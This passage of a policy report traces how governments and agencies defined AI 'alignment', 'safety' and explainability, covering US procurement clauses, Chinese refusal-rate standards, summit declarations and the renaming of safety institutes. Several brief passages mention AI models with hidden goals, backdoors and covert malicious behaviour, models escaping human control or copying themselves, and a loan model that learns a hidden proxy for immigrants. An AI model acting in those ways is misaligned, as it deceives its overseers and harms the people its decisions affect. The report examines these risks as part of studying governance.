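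The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more precise. Its chapter on safety and security lists tendencies that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. "Misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" are separate entries, as are hallucination and discriminatory bias. The example given for human values is disregard for fundamental rights, which European law defines, so the choice of values isn't left to each company. An auditor who follows the list would check whether a model follows instructions separately from whether it respects rights.

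### Socialist values and the DeepSeek evaluation

China regulates the values of AI models without relying on the word "alignment". The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In February 2024, a national standards committee turned these rules into tests with pass marks. A provider should have at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

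These rules easily meet the outcome test because they determine what a company must test before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. In Jha and colleagues' terms, they are a case of social judiciousness in which the state sets the standard.

American officials then used "alignment" to describe a fault. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". That September the centre published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models used for comparison. An answer about Taiwan that helps a model satisfy Chinese regulators could count against it in the American evaluation.

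The evaluation didn't require anyone to do anything. Several American agencies and states had banned DeepSeek from official devices months earlier, mainly over privacy and security, so the evaluation's findings can't have caused those bans. The Action Plan's use of the word "alignment" probably didn't matter much either, since "agreement with Communist Party talking points" would have led to the same study.

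### The order on "woke AI"

On the day the Action Plan appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order doesn't use the word "alignment", but it regulates what many researchers would call alignment. Federal agencies may buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

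The order's leading example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order says the developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. If so, the developer's attempt to meet one social standard made the system worse at its task, which is the kind of conflict Jha and colleagues describe. The order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a term from discussions of catastrophic risk to refer to the quality of a product rather than human extinction.

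The two principles can conflict. When political parties disagree about a scientific finding, a model may look partisan if it reports the finding accurately, and may mislead if it gives both sides equal weight. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with the Biden administration's concern about unlawful discrimination. It also asks what freedom from dogmas such as DEI would mean in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to discriminate.

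Trump's language on signing the order was stronger than the order itself. Axios, in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), quoted him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Under the order, a developer may deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Neutrality in the operative text is therefore partly a duty of disclosure, and a company could sell the government a model with a known slant if it was open about it.

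### What the budget office asked for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December. New contracts for language models had to include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For every language model, an agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

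- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data, often called a "card"
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts, such as the same question about politicians from two different parties, to check whether the model treats them alike.

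OMB's restatement of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", so it reads as a ban on manipulating answers in favour of any ideology. OMB also recognised that the principles matter more for some tools than for others. OMB expected truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a program that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Unlike the order, the memorandum uses the language of alignment. Agencies that adopt free, open-source models should check "the alignment of such models with" the two principles, and they may request extra information to be sure that a model "will align" with them. Here the word means conformity with a written policy. The word "compliance", which OMB uses elsewhere in the document, would have created the same duties.

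Lawyers and analysts disagreed about how much the memorandum changed. In *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the law firm Crowell & Moring called it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because federal purchasing can influence how companies develop their products. But the firm also considered the guidance relatively limited, since agencies may still buy any particular model and vendors mainly have to provide information. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that vendors could evaluate themselves and that existing contracts would receive little scrutiny. The objection about existing contracts is fair, because OMB asked agencies to amend them only where practicable, though at the latest before extending them.

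### One principle, several contracts

Agencies then gave the same two principles different legal force. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued the strictest rules among these documents, under the same title as OMB's memorandum. Its contract clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in a system's default behaviour. Contractors must test for bias, correct at their own expense any material bias the government finds, and check every year that the system still complies. If they don't fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

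The required tests cover demographic as well as ideological bias, so a contractor working under an order against DEI still has to check whether its model treats demographic groups differently. This is consistent with the order, which includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex in its definition of DEI. But an engineer who reads only the contract might not realize that the order behind it opposes DEI.

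The clause does not cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department said that applying the policy to research raised complex questions, and it promised further guidance.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, revised its proposed neutrality requirement for AI twice in 2026. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared it with the June draft in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* and found that only the neutrality duty had become stricter. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia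 had "major issues" with parts of the revised draft, among them the "unbiased AI principles". By autumn, GSA had removed most of the neutrality wording, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Must "ensure" that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually |
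| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" of any kind | Ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" removed |
| Government testing | For bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things | Government keeps the right to test | Again includes "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Contractor's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

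The June draft contract listed ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, including training data, the system prompt and fine-tuning. Four years earlier, in 2022, OpenAI's researchers had presented fine-tuning on human preferences as a way to align a model with its users. The technique can do both, because it moves a model towards whatever its trainers prefer.

The June wording required contractors to guarantee neutrality, while the final wording requires reasonable efforts towards factual answers. The final wording also lets the government test the model for ideological content and suspend its use at any time, so a contractor could still lose the business over a poor test result. The clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley,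 explains that it doesn't cover language models that contractors use only in their internal systems.

By contrast, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for both principles on 20 October, with a memorandum that described compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory. But the memorandum also lets each part of the department "tailor the language" to the context and risk of a purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The housing department, HUD, has issued a purchasing instruction under the same order and guidance.

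Procurement rules therefore did change, and how officials defined neutrality affected what vendors had to do. A vendor selling the same chatbot to the Energy Department and through GSA could face an annual check for viewpoint bias under one contract and a duty of reasonable effort under the other. The word "alignment" had little to do with these duties, since the order created them without using the word and OMB used it only as a synonym for compliance.

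The chosen meaning also determines what auditors look for. Testing with paired prompts can show whether a model praises one party's politicians more warmly than the other's, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether the model pursues hidden goals. A company could therefore meet every neutrality requirement in these contracts with a system that fails the standard of takeover avoidance. None of these documents claims otherwise, but an official or vendor would mislead readers by calling a model that had passed such tests "aligned" and letting them assume the broader sense.

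### When a company's limits count as values

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mainly about permitted uses, but some documents connect it with values. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and by June a federal court had issued an injunction against the designation. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) calls Anthropic's conditions "value-based restrictions" and argues that the government treated them as improper interference in the military's right to use the technology.

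The national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as Fudan University quotes it. It also calls for contracts that stop a company from disabling or materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. "Steerable" and "controllable" are close to the 2016 idea of a machine that serves its operators' interests, and the memorandum makes clear that the operator is the government, not the developer.

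GSA's March draft included a single contract clause that required political neutrality and, in a separate paragraph, barred the AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic had objected to that condition in its dispute with the Pentagon, as the law firm Venable noted in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GSA's June draft dropped the licence term and the ban on refusals but tightened the neutrality duty. This suggests that its drafters saw a vendor's limits on use and a model's political slant as different problems. For example, a company that won't let its model select targets has made a moral choice, but the model may still answer factual questions as neutrally as any other.

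### Whose values were always at issue

"Alignment" was arguably never a purely technical term, because researchers always had to decide whose values count. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 of the interests of a system's operators, which was already a choice, because operators and the public can want different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the technical and moral parts of the problem can't be fully separated, and that aligning a system with a person's instructions differs from aligning it with that person's intentions, preferences or interests.

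The InstructGPT paper has a section on whom the model was aligned to. It says the model reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. On this view, the researchers left open whom a model should be aligned to, and Schumer's democratic values, China's socialist values and Trump's neutrality are further answers to that question. Governments therefore did not misuse the concept of alignment by choosing values, though they may have chosen badly.

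*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the word "alignment" misleadingly suggests two well-defined things that only need to be brought into line. The word hides the choice between people's goals, preferences and values, and the difficulty of combining many people's preferences into one. It also hides a problem with relying on stated preferences: disadvantaged people sometimes learn to expect less than they should, so a system that gives them what they ask for may still treat them badly. The word can also be a euphemism. When a biased program affects whether someone gets a job or a loan, it harms that person, and calling this "misalignment" makes the harm sound like a mechanical fault.

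The reply is most convincing for social judiciousness, where people mostly disagree about which standard to use. It explains less about takeover avoidance. As Jha and colleagues point out, almost nobody wants machines to take control, and those who give the problem low priority mostly do so because they find a takeover implausible. Democrats, Republicans and Chinese officials could keep disagreeing about values and still want the same answer to Russell's question about keeping power over machines.

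## What does "AI safety" cover in official documents, and why did governments drop the word?

American officials were already using "AI safety" in October 2016, when the Obama White House published two reports on artificial intelligence. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* used "safety" much as engineers do. It said developers should keep a system in the laboratory until they have good reason to believe that releasing it won't create an unacceptable risk of serious harm, and that they could learn how to show this from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. It treated fairness as a related but separate problem.

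*Preparing for the Future* concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. The companion research plan made the safety and security of AI one of its seven strategies, and included under it the "value alignment" of systems that might one day rewrite their own software. Fairness came under another strategy, on ethical, legal and social effects. In 2016, then, the official use of "safety" left some room for catastrophic risk but did not include discrimination.

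### How far the word stretched

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and how much risk is acceptable depends on the industry and the use. Fearnley and Habli explain that these harms are mostly direct and physical, such as death, burns, damaged infrastructure and pollution, but also include severe psychological injury. They chose this definition as their baseline partly because industry already uses it. It underlies IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, and companies often cite compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

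British documents from around the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, go far beyond that baseline. The government's discussion paper for the summit divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and counted bias, unfairness and labour market disruption as societal harms. The new UK AI Safety Institute's list of "safety-relevant properties" included a system's psychological effects, its influence on democracy and "systemic discrimination". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, also urged the government to define safety broadly. Its own list of safety harms included poor labour practices in the AI supply chain, which a safety engineer would not normally assess.

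The White House reports of 2016 are a closer baseline than safety engineering because they were about AI. Like safety engineering, they kept fairness separate from safety, so governments did widen the word "safety" when they included injustice in it. The case that they also widened it to include existential risk is weaker, because the 2016 research plan already touched on that risk.

Fearnley and Habli's evidence for a downward spread, to milder harms, has some flaws. They cite Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as a ban on manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm", but those words come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The final 2024 article requires "significant harm", which rules out mild cases, and it bans the practices without calling them unsafe. Fearnley and Habli also report that mental state deteriorated in over 34.4% of "participants" who regularly talked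 to character-based chatbots, but the users in the study they cite, by Qiu and colleagues, were simulated. The British institute's own list, which mentions psychological effects, is better evidence of official interest in milder harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue against the field's habits of reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems and treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Their reasons are partly practical. A field's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians invite as experts. If bias counts as a safety problem, people who study bias should take part when a government discusses safety.

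This is an argument about what the word ought to mean, so official usage can't refute it. But it changes how the later renamings look. A safety institute that stops working on bias has given up part of its subject under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but has returned to its proper job under the engineering definition.

In a 2023 *Science* article, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that people who are unrestrained use digital technology to gain money and power, and that this harms rights, justice and democratic government. They concluded that AI safety has to include "understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too" (quoted in Fearnley and Habli). *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined how three chatbot developers treat safety in 75 public documents.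 It found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable, and that they presented governance mainly as a matter for internal committees, along with selective calls for regulation.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments held four large AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and each ended with a non-binding declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts the references to safety in each declaration.

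| Summit | References to safety | Position of the US and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | Both endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | Both endorsed |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | Both declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | Both endorsed |

Word counts are a crude measure, and reading the passages is more informative. The Bletchley figure includes three uses of "safe", and a summit with "Safety" in its title was likely to produce a declaration that used the word often.

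In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the EU listed safety among the matters that need attention, along with human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. The next paragraph covers "particular safety risks" from the most capable models. These include deliberate misuse and problems of control and "alignment with human intent", which Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act describes in the same words.

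John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The wording only partly supports this. The declaration lists safety and fairness separately, which implies that they are different things, as the White House had treated them in 2016. But the sentence about "particular safety risks" suggests that the matters in the paragraph before it were also safety risks, of a more general kind. Diplomats who disagreed about the scope of "safety" could all accept that sentence.

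The Paris statement praised the earlier summits' work on AI safety, but its own priorities were access, sustainability and inclusion. Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. As Singh and colleagues recount, the British government said the statement didn't go far enough on AI's impact on national security. US Vice President JD Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation and ask for more attention to AI's opportunities.

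The New Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) replaced "safe" with "secure". At Bletchley, governments had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. The corresponding sentence in the New Delhi declaration drops both the urgency and the mention of risks: "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Neither "risk" nor "harm" appears anywhere in the declaration. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" endorses industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

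India had sometimes used the word "safety". One of the summit's working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and according to Singh and colleagues it proposed a shared collection of testing tools named the AI Safety Commons. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", apparently the same project. The change came before the leaders met. In the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) file, a draft dated 10 February already contains the final version of the paragraph on security. American officials' remarks at the summit therefore cannot have caused the change, though the officials may have pressed for it earlier.

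Some journalists used the word "safety" to describe the declaration even though its signatories had not. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration as cautious about "AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens. The declaration mentions none of these. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, said the declaration showed a global shift toward "voluntary safety measures", but the signatories had written only of security and voluntary measures. A reader of either report could easily think that nearly ninety governments had restated the concerns raised at Bletchley. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, described the text more accurately when she told AFP that it was "another round of generic voluntary promises".

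The Group of Seven (G7), a group of rich democracies, made the same shift over a longer period. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* in Lawfare, found that the G7's early statements on AI, from 2016 to 2018, were mostly enthusiastic. In the 2018 Charlevoix statement, leaders promised to encourage companies to deal with "security, safety, gender and other biases and potential misuse", which again made safety one concern among several. The emphasis changed after ChatGPT was released, and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covered biological threats and models that might copy themselves, as well as misinformation. In June 2025, the G7's *Statement on AI for Prosperity* didn't use the word "safety" at all. The main risks it raised were strain on power grids and some people or firms missing out on the technology.

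### Why the word became a liability

Kraus considers the Trump administration the largest cause of the change, but not a sufficient one. France, Germany and Italy were already opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the EU's AI Act could kill it. Competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing revenues also contributed.

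As "safety" came to cover more subjects, its opponents also gained an argument against it. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of pushing "so-called 'safety' standards" that, in his view, matched the Biden administration's censorship on race and gender. Kraus accepts that the complaint has some basis, since "AI safety" sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing those three subjects from the Commerce Department's guidance on managing AI risks. Kraus suspects that the administration may distrust any international discussion of AI risk, even when only a small part of it concerns these subjects.

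The administration's objection went beyond the social issues. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's science adviser, attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and, a few sentences later, policy based on "safety and speculative risks". He was rejecting both of the additions that Fearnley and Habli identify, injustice and distant catastrophe. A narrower meaning of "safety" might have avoided the first complaint, but probably not the second.

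Yet in the same speech, Kratsios said public trust in AI required a national framework to protect children, workers and families. Regulators elsewhere would call much of that "safety". He welcomed the changes in the summits' titles, from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic", because he thought many international forums still kept up a general atmosphere of fear.

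### One word for both in Chinese

English speakers usually distinguish safety from security by whether someone intends harm. De and colleagues quote a definition of security as protection from deliberate threats, and of safety as protection from situations that are likely to cause harm. The Chinese word "anquan" covers both. Writers can add a qualifier, as in "wangluo anquan" (cybersecurity), but "AI anquan" on its own may refer to accidents, attacks, forbidden content or national security. A 2024 Chinese standard that requires providers to test chatbots for socialist values has "anquan" in its title, and English translations of the title have used both "basic safety requirements" and "basic security requirements". German "Sicherheit" and Spanish "seguridad" are similarly broad.

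China endorsed both the Bletchley and the New Delhi declarations. "Safe" and "secure" are both naturally translated as "anquan", so a Chinese reader could easily miss the change between them that English-speaking commentators found striking. The ambiguity makes joint statements easier to sign, because each government can read its own priorities into a promise to cooperate on AI "anquan", but it also makes them weaker evidence of agreement. A British official might be thinking of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, while a Chinese official might also be thinking of one that criticises the Communist Party.

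### Four new names

From early 2025, governments removed "safety" from the names of four official bodies and chose a different replacement each time.

| Old name | Date of change | New name | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Focus on serious risks with security implications |
| US AI Safety Institute | 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping systems secure |
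| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Published 9 December 2025 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Help the science of evaluation keep pace with AI |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | 29 May 2026 | NIST AI Consortium | Broader scope, with a focus on innovation and adoption |

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit closed. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't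 change", which is consistent with that statement only if the institute had not been doing much on bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Bias would fall to other programmes in the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination. The letter ends with a warning, taken from the International AI Safety Report, that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. "Security" therefore covers both deliberate attacks and the possibility of machines escaping human control, which was the central worry of alignment research in 2016. The British government replaced "safety" with "security" but kept part of the old meaning.

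The American announcement had a much sharper tone. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The phrasing is odd, since the usual accusation was that censorship hid behind safety, and in the next breath he promised to keep AI systems secure "to our national security standards". The statement from the US Department of Commerce gives CAISI several tasks:

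- make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, and the state of international competition
- look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

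The last of these has little to do with safety in any of its senses. The word "demonstrable" may also matter, because an official could use it to exclude work on loss of control. A laboratory can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but the loss of control that worries alignment researchers involves systems more capable than those available for testing. Still, "such as" means that the three named risks are only examples.

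### Did the work change?

Many critics took the new names to mean a smaller mission. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut attention to bias, and feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. Kraus called this backpedalling on a 2023 pledge. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the change as a turn towards using AI in defence, citing the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. That description goes further than the announcement, as the partnership's stated purpose was to assess the risks of the most capable models.

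Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) made a similar case about the American institute in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. The institute had started from the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", and they thought its successor, CAISI, put speed and competitiveness first. They also noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to turn the institute into a single "front door" to government. Three months later Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact". The resemblance suggests that OpenAI's request had some influence, though businesses often ask for a single point of contact. The article appeared a month after the renaming, so its evidence covers CAISI's stated aims, not its later actions.

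People closer to the institutes tended to stress continuity. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that the renamed centre would still evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities. Hogarth and the advocacy group had reasons to be reassuring, since he had an institute to run and the group wanted the testing to continue.

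The tests are better evidence. In late 2024, when both institutes still had "Safety" in their names, they jointly tested what Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development before the models were released. Their published reports had no section on bias. That November, the American institute also set up a taskforce on national security testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. The testing of new models was therefore already about security, and the British government's claim of continuity is fair for that work. But the government did give up a commitment to study bias, which had been part of the institute's official remit but not a visible part of these tests.

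The British institute continued to support alignment research under its new name. In July 2025, five months after the change, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. An institute concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to fund this work. The institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office, and the AI Security Institute page gives its mission as providing governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That mission mentions neither "safety" nor "security", and it is close to the American institute's 2024 description of itself, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, as a body for "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI".

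CAISI changed more than its British counterpart, mostly by taking on new work. It inherited the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the old institute in August 2024. In September 2025 both companies described continuing tests with CAISI, in which government experts looked for security flaws in their products. CAISI made further testing agreements in 2026. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had no precedent. It measured how often a Chinese model repeated Communist Party narratives, which brought bias back into the institute's work as a question of foreign propaganda.

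The new names probably didn't cause these changes. The American institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office and four months before the renaming. The administration had already decided to favour innovation over precaution, and it could have given the old institute the same list of tasks. In Britain, the government announced the new name and the narrower remit on the same day, so the dates don't show whether one caused the other. But it could have dropped the work on bias and kept the word "safety", since engineers had used the word in that narrower sense for decades.

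The international network changed least. When it began in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a new name after a meeting in San Diego a year later. The network kept the same ten members, with Britain as coordinator. Its stated purpose was now to measure and evaluate advanced AI, but comparing evaluation methods had been part of its job from the start. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members later met in Seoul and produced guidance on evaluating models. "Measurement" is also a convenient word for a group whose American member is now under orders to resist foreign regulation, because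 it doesn't commit anyone to acting on the results.

Of the four, only the consortium asked outsiders to sign a document accepting the change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, founded it in 2023 to bring companies, universities and other groups into its work on AI safety. It grew to more than 280 organisations, according to the Federal Register notice from NIST (2026). NIST says the renamed group will focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and FedScoop reported that it would keep some of its earlier work. Existing members don't have to reapply, but MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that they must sign an amendment accepting the new, broader scope if they want to stay.

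## Why did policymakers hear both that AI must explain itself and that the black box had been opened?

In engineering, a black box is a device that people know only through its inputs and outputs. In late 2023, participants in the US Senate's closed forums on AI gave senators incompatible answers about whether the term fits modern AI. WRAL TechWire (2023) reported that Mike Capps of the software company Howso thought it did, because mainstream systems couldn't give users details of how they reached a response. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a statement to a different forum on 6 December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he acknowledged that supporters of AI safety guidelines often raised the "blackbox" problem, but wrote that recent advances had "now solved" it. Both men had a commercial interest in the answer. Howso makes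 a rival kind of AI that can show which data it used, and Casado's firm invests in AI companies and was arguing against limits on open-source models.

Since 2018, European law has entitled people to information about automated decisions that affect them. Part of the confusion comes from the verb "explain", which can mean giving a rejected bank customer a reason, imitating a complicated model with a simple formula, or describing what happens inside the model. A company may be able to do one of these but not the others.

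### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, and lends only if the estimate is 10% or less. An applicant with €12,000 of existing debt gets an estimate of 14%, and the bank refuses the loan. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the network's calculation for applicants like this one comes down to

estimated risk (%) = 2 + 0.5 × existing debt (in thousands of euros) + 6 × R

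where R is something the network learned to work out for itself. R is 1 for people who moved into certain districts within the past two years and 0 for everyone else. The applicant moved eight months ago, so the total is 2 + 6 + 6 = 14. Nobody at the bank knows that R exists.

The bank could explain in its letter that the applicant has too much debt and would have got the loan with a debt of €4,000. This is true, since 2 + 2 + 6 = 10. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The bank can find one by changing details of the application and rerunning the model until the answer changes, so it doesn't have to look inside the model. The applicant learns what to change, or has grounds to complain if the bank has the wrong figure for the debt.

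An analyst could instead build a post-hoc approximation by making many small changes to the application, recording the network's estimates and fitting a simple formula to them. The formula would show that each extra €1,000 of debt adds half a percentage point to the estimate. It would give no weight to the date of the move, because R stays at 1 whether the applicant moved seven, eight or nine months ago. The approximation is perfectly accurate for small changes like these, but it misses the six percentage points that R adds.

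An account of the internal mechanism would identify R and show that without it the estimate would have been 8%, low enough for a loan. It might also show that R mostly picks out recent immigrants, in which case the bank may be discriminating unlawfully even though it never asked where anyone was born. This account is by far the hardest to get, because a real network has no labels for the quantities it computes and usually spreads each of them over many artificial neurons.

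### Nine years of argument over a right

The claim that European law requires explanations became popular before the law took effect, through a short paper by two Oxford researchers. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Articles 13 and 14 add that people should receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Firms had good reason to find out what this required, because fines could reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

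Goodman and Flaxman thought that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, such as which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Their simulation shows why the loan question is hard to answer from a list of reasons. Every applicant had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The simulated lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. With 500 people in the data, non-white applicants got no loans whenever they made up less than 30% of the population, because the lender had less data on them. A letter telling these applicants that they had missed the required score would have been accurate without revealing the cause.

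By 2017 the supposed right had spread well beyond the paper. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, listed a House of Commons committee, the British data protection regulator, *Wired* and *Forbes* among those repeating the claim. They distinguished between two kinds of explanation. A lender might explain how its system works in general, such as the types of data it uses and what the score is for. It might also explain how it reached a particular decision, including the applicant's score, the data behind it and the weight of each item. A lender can give the general explanation at any time, but usually can't explain a decision before making it. On their reading, the GDPR required only the general explanation, which they called a "right to be informed".

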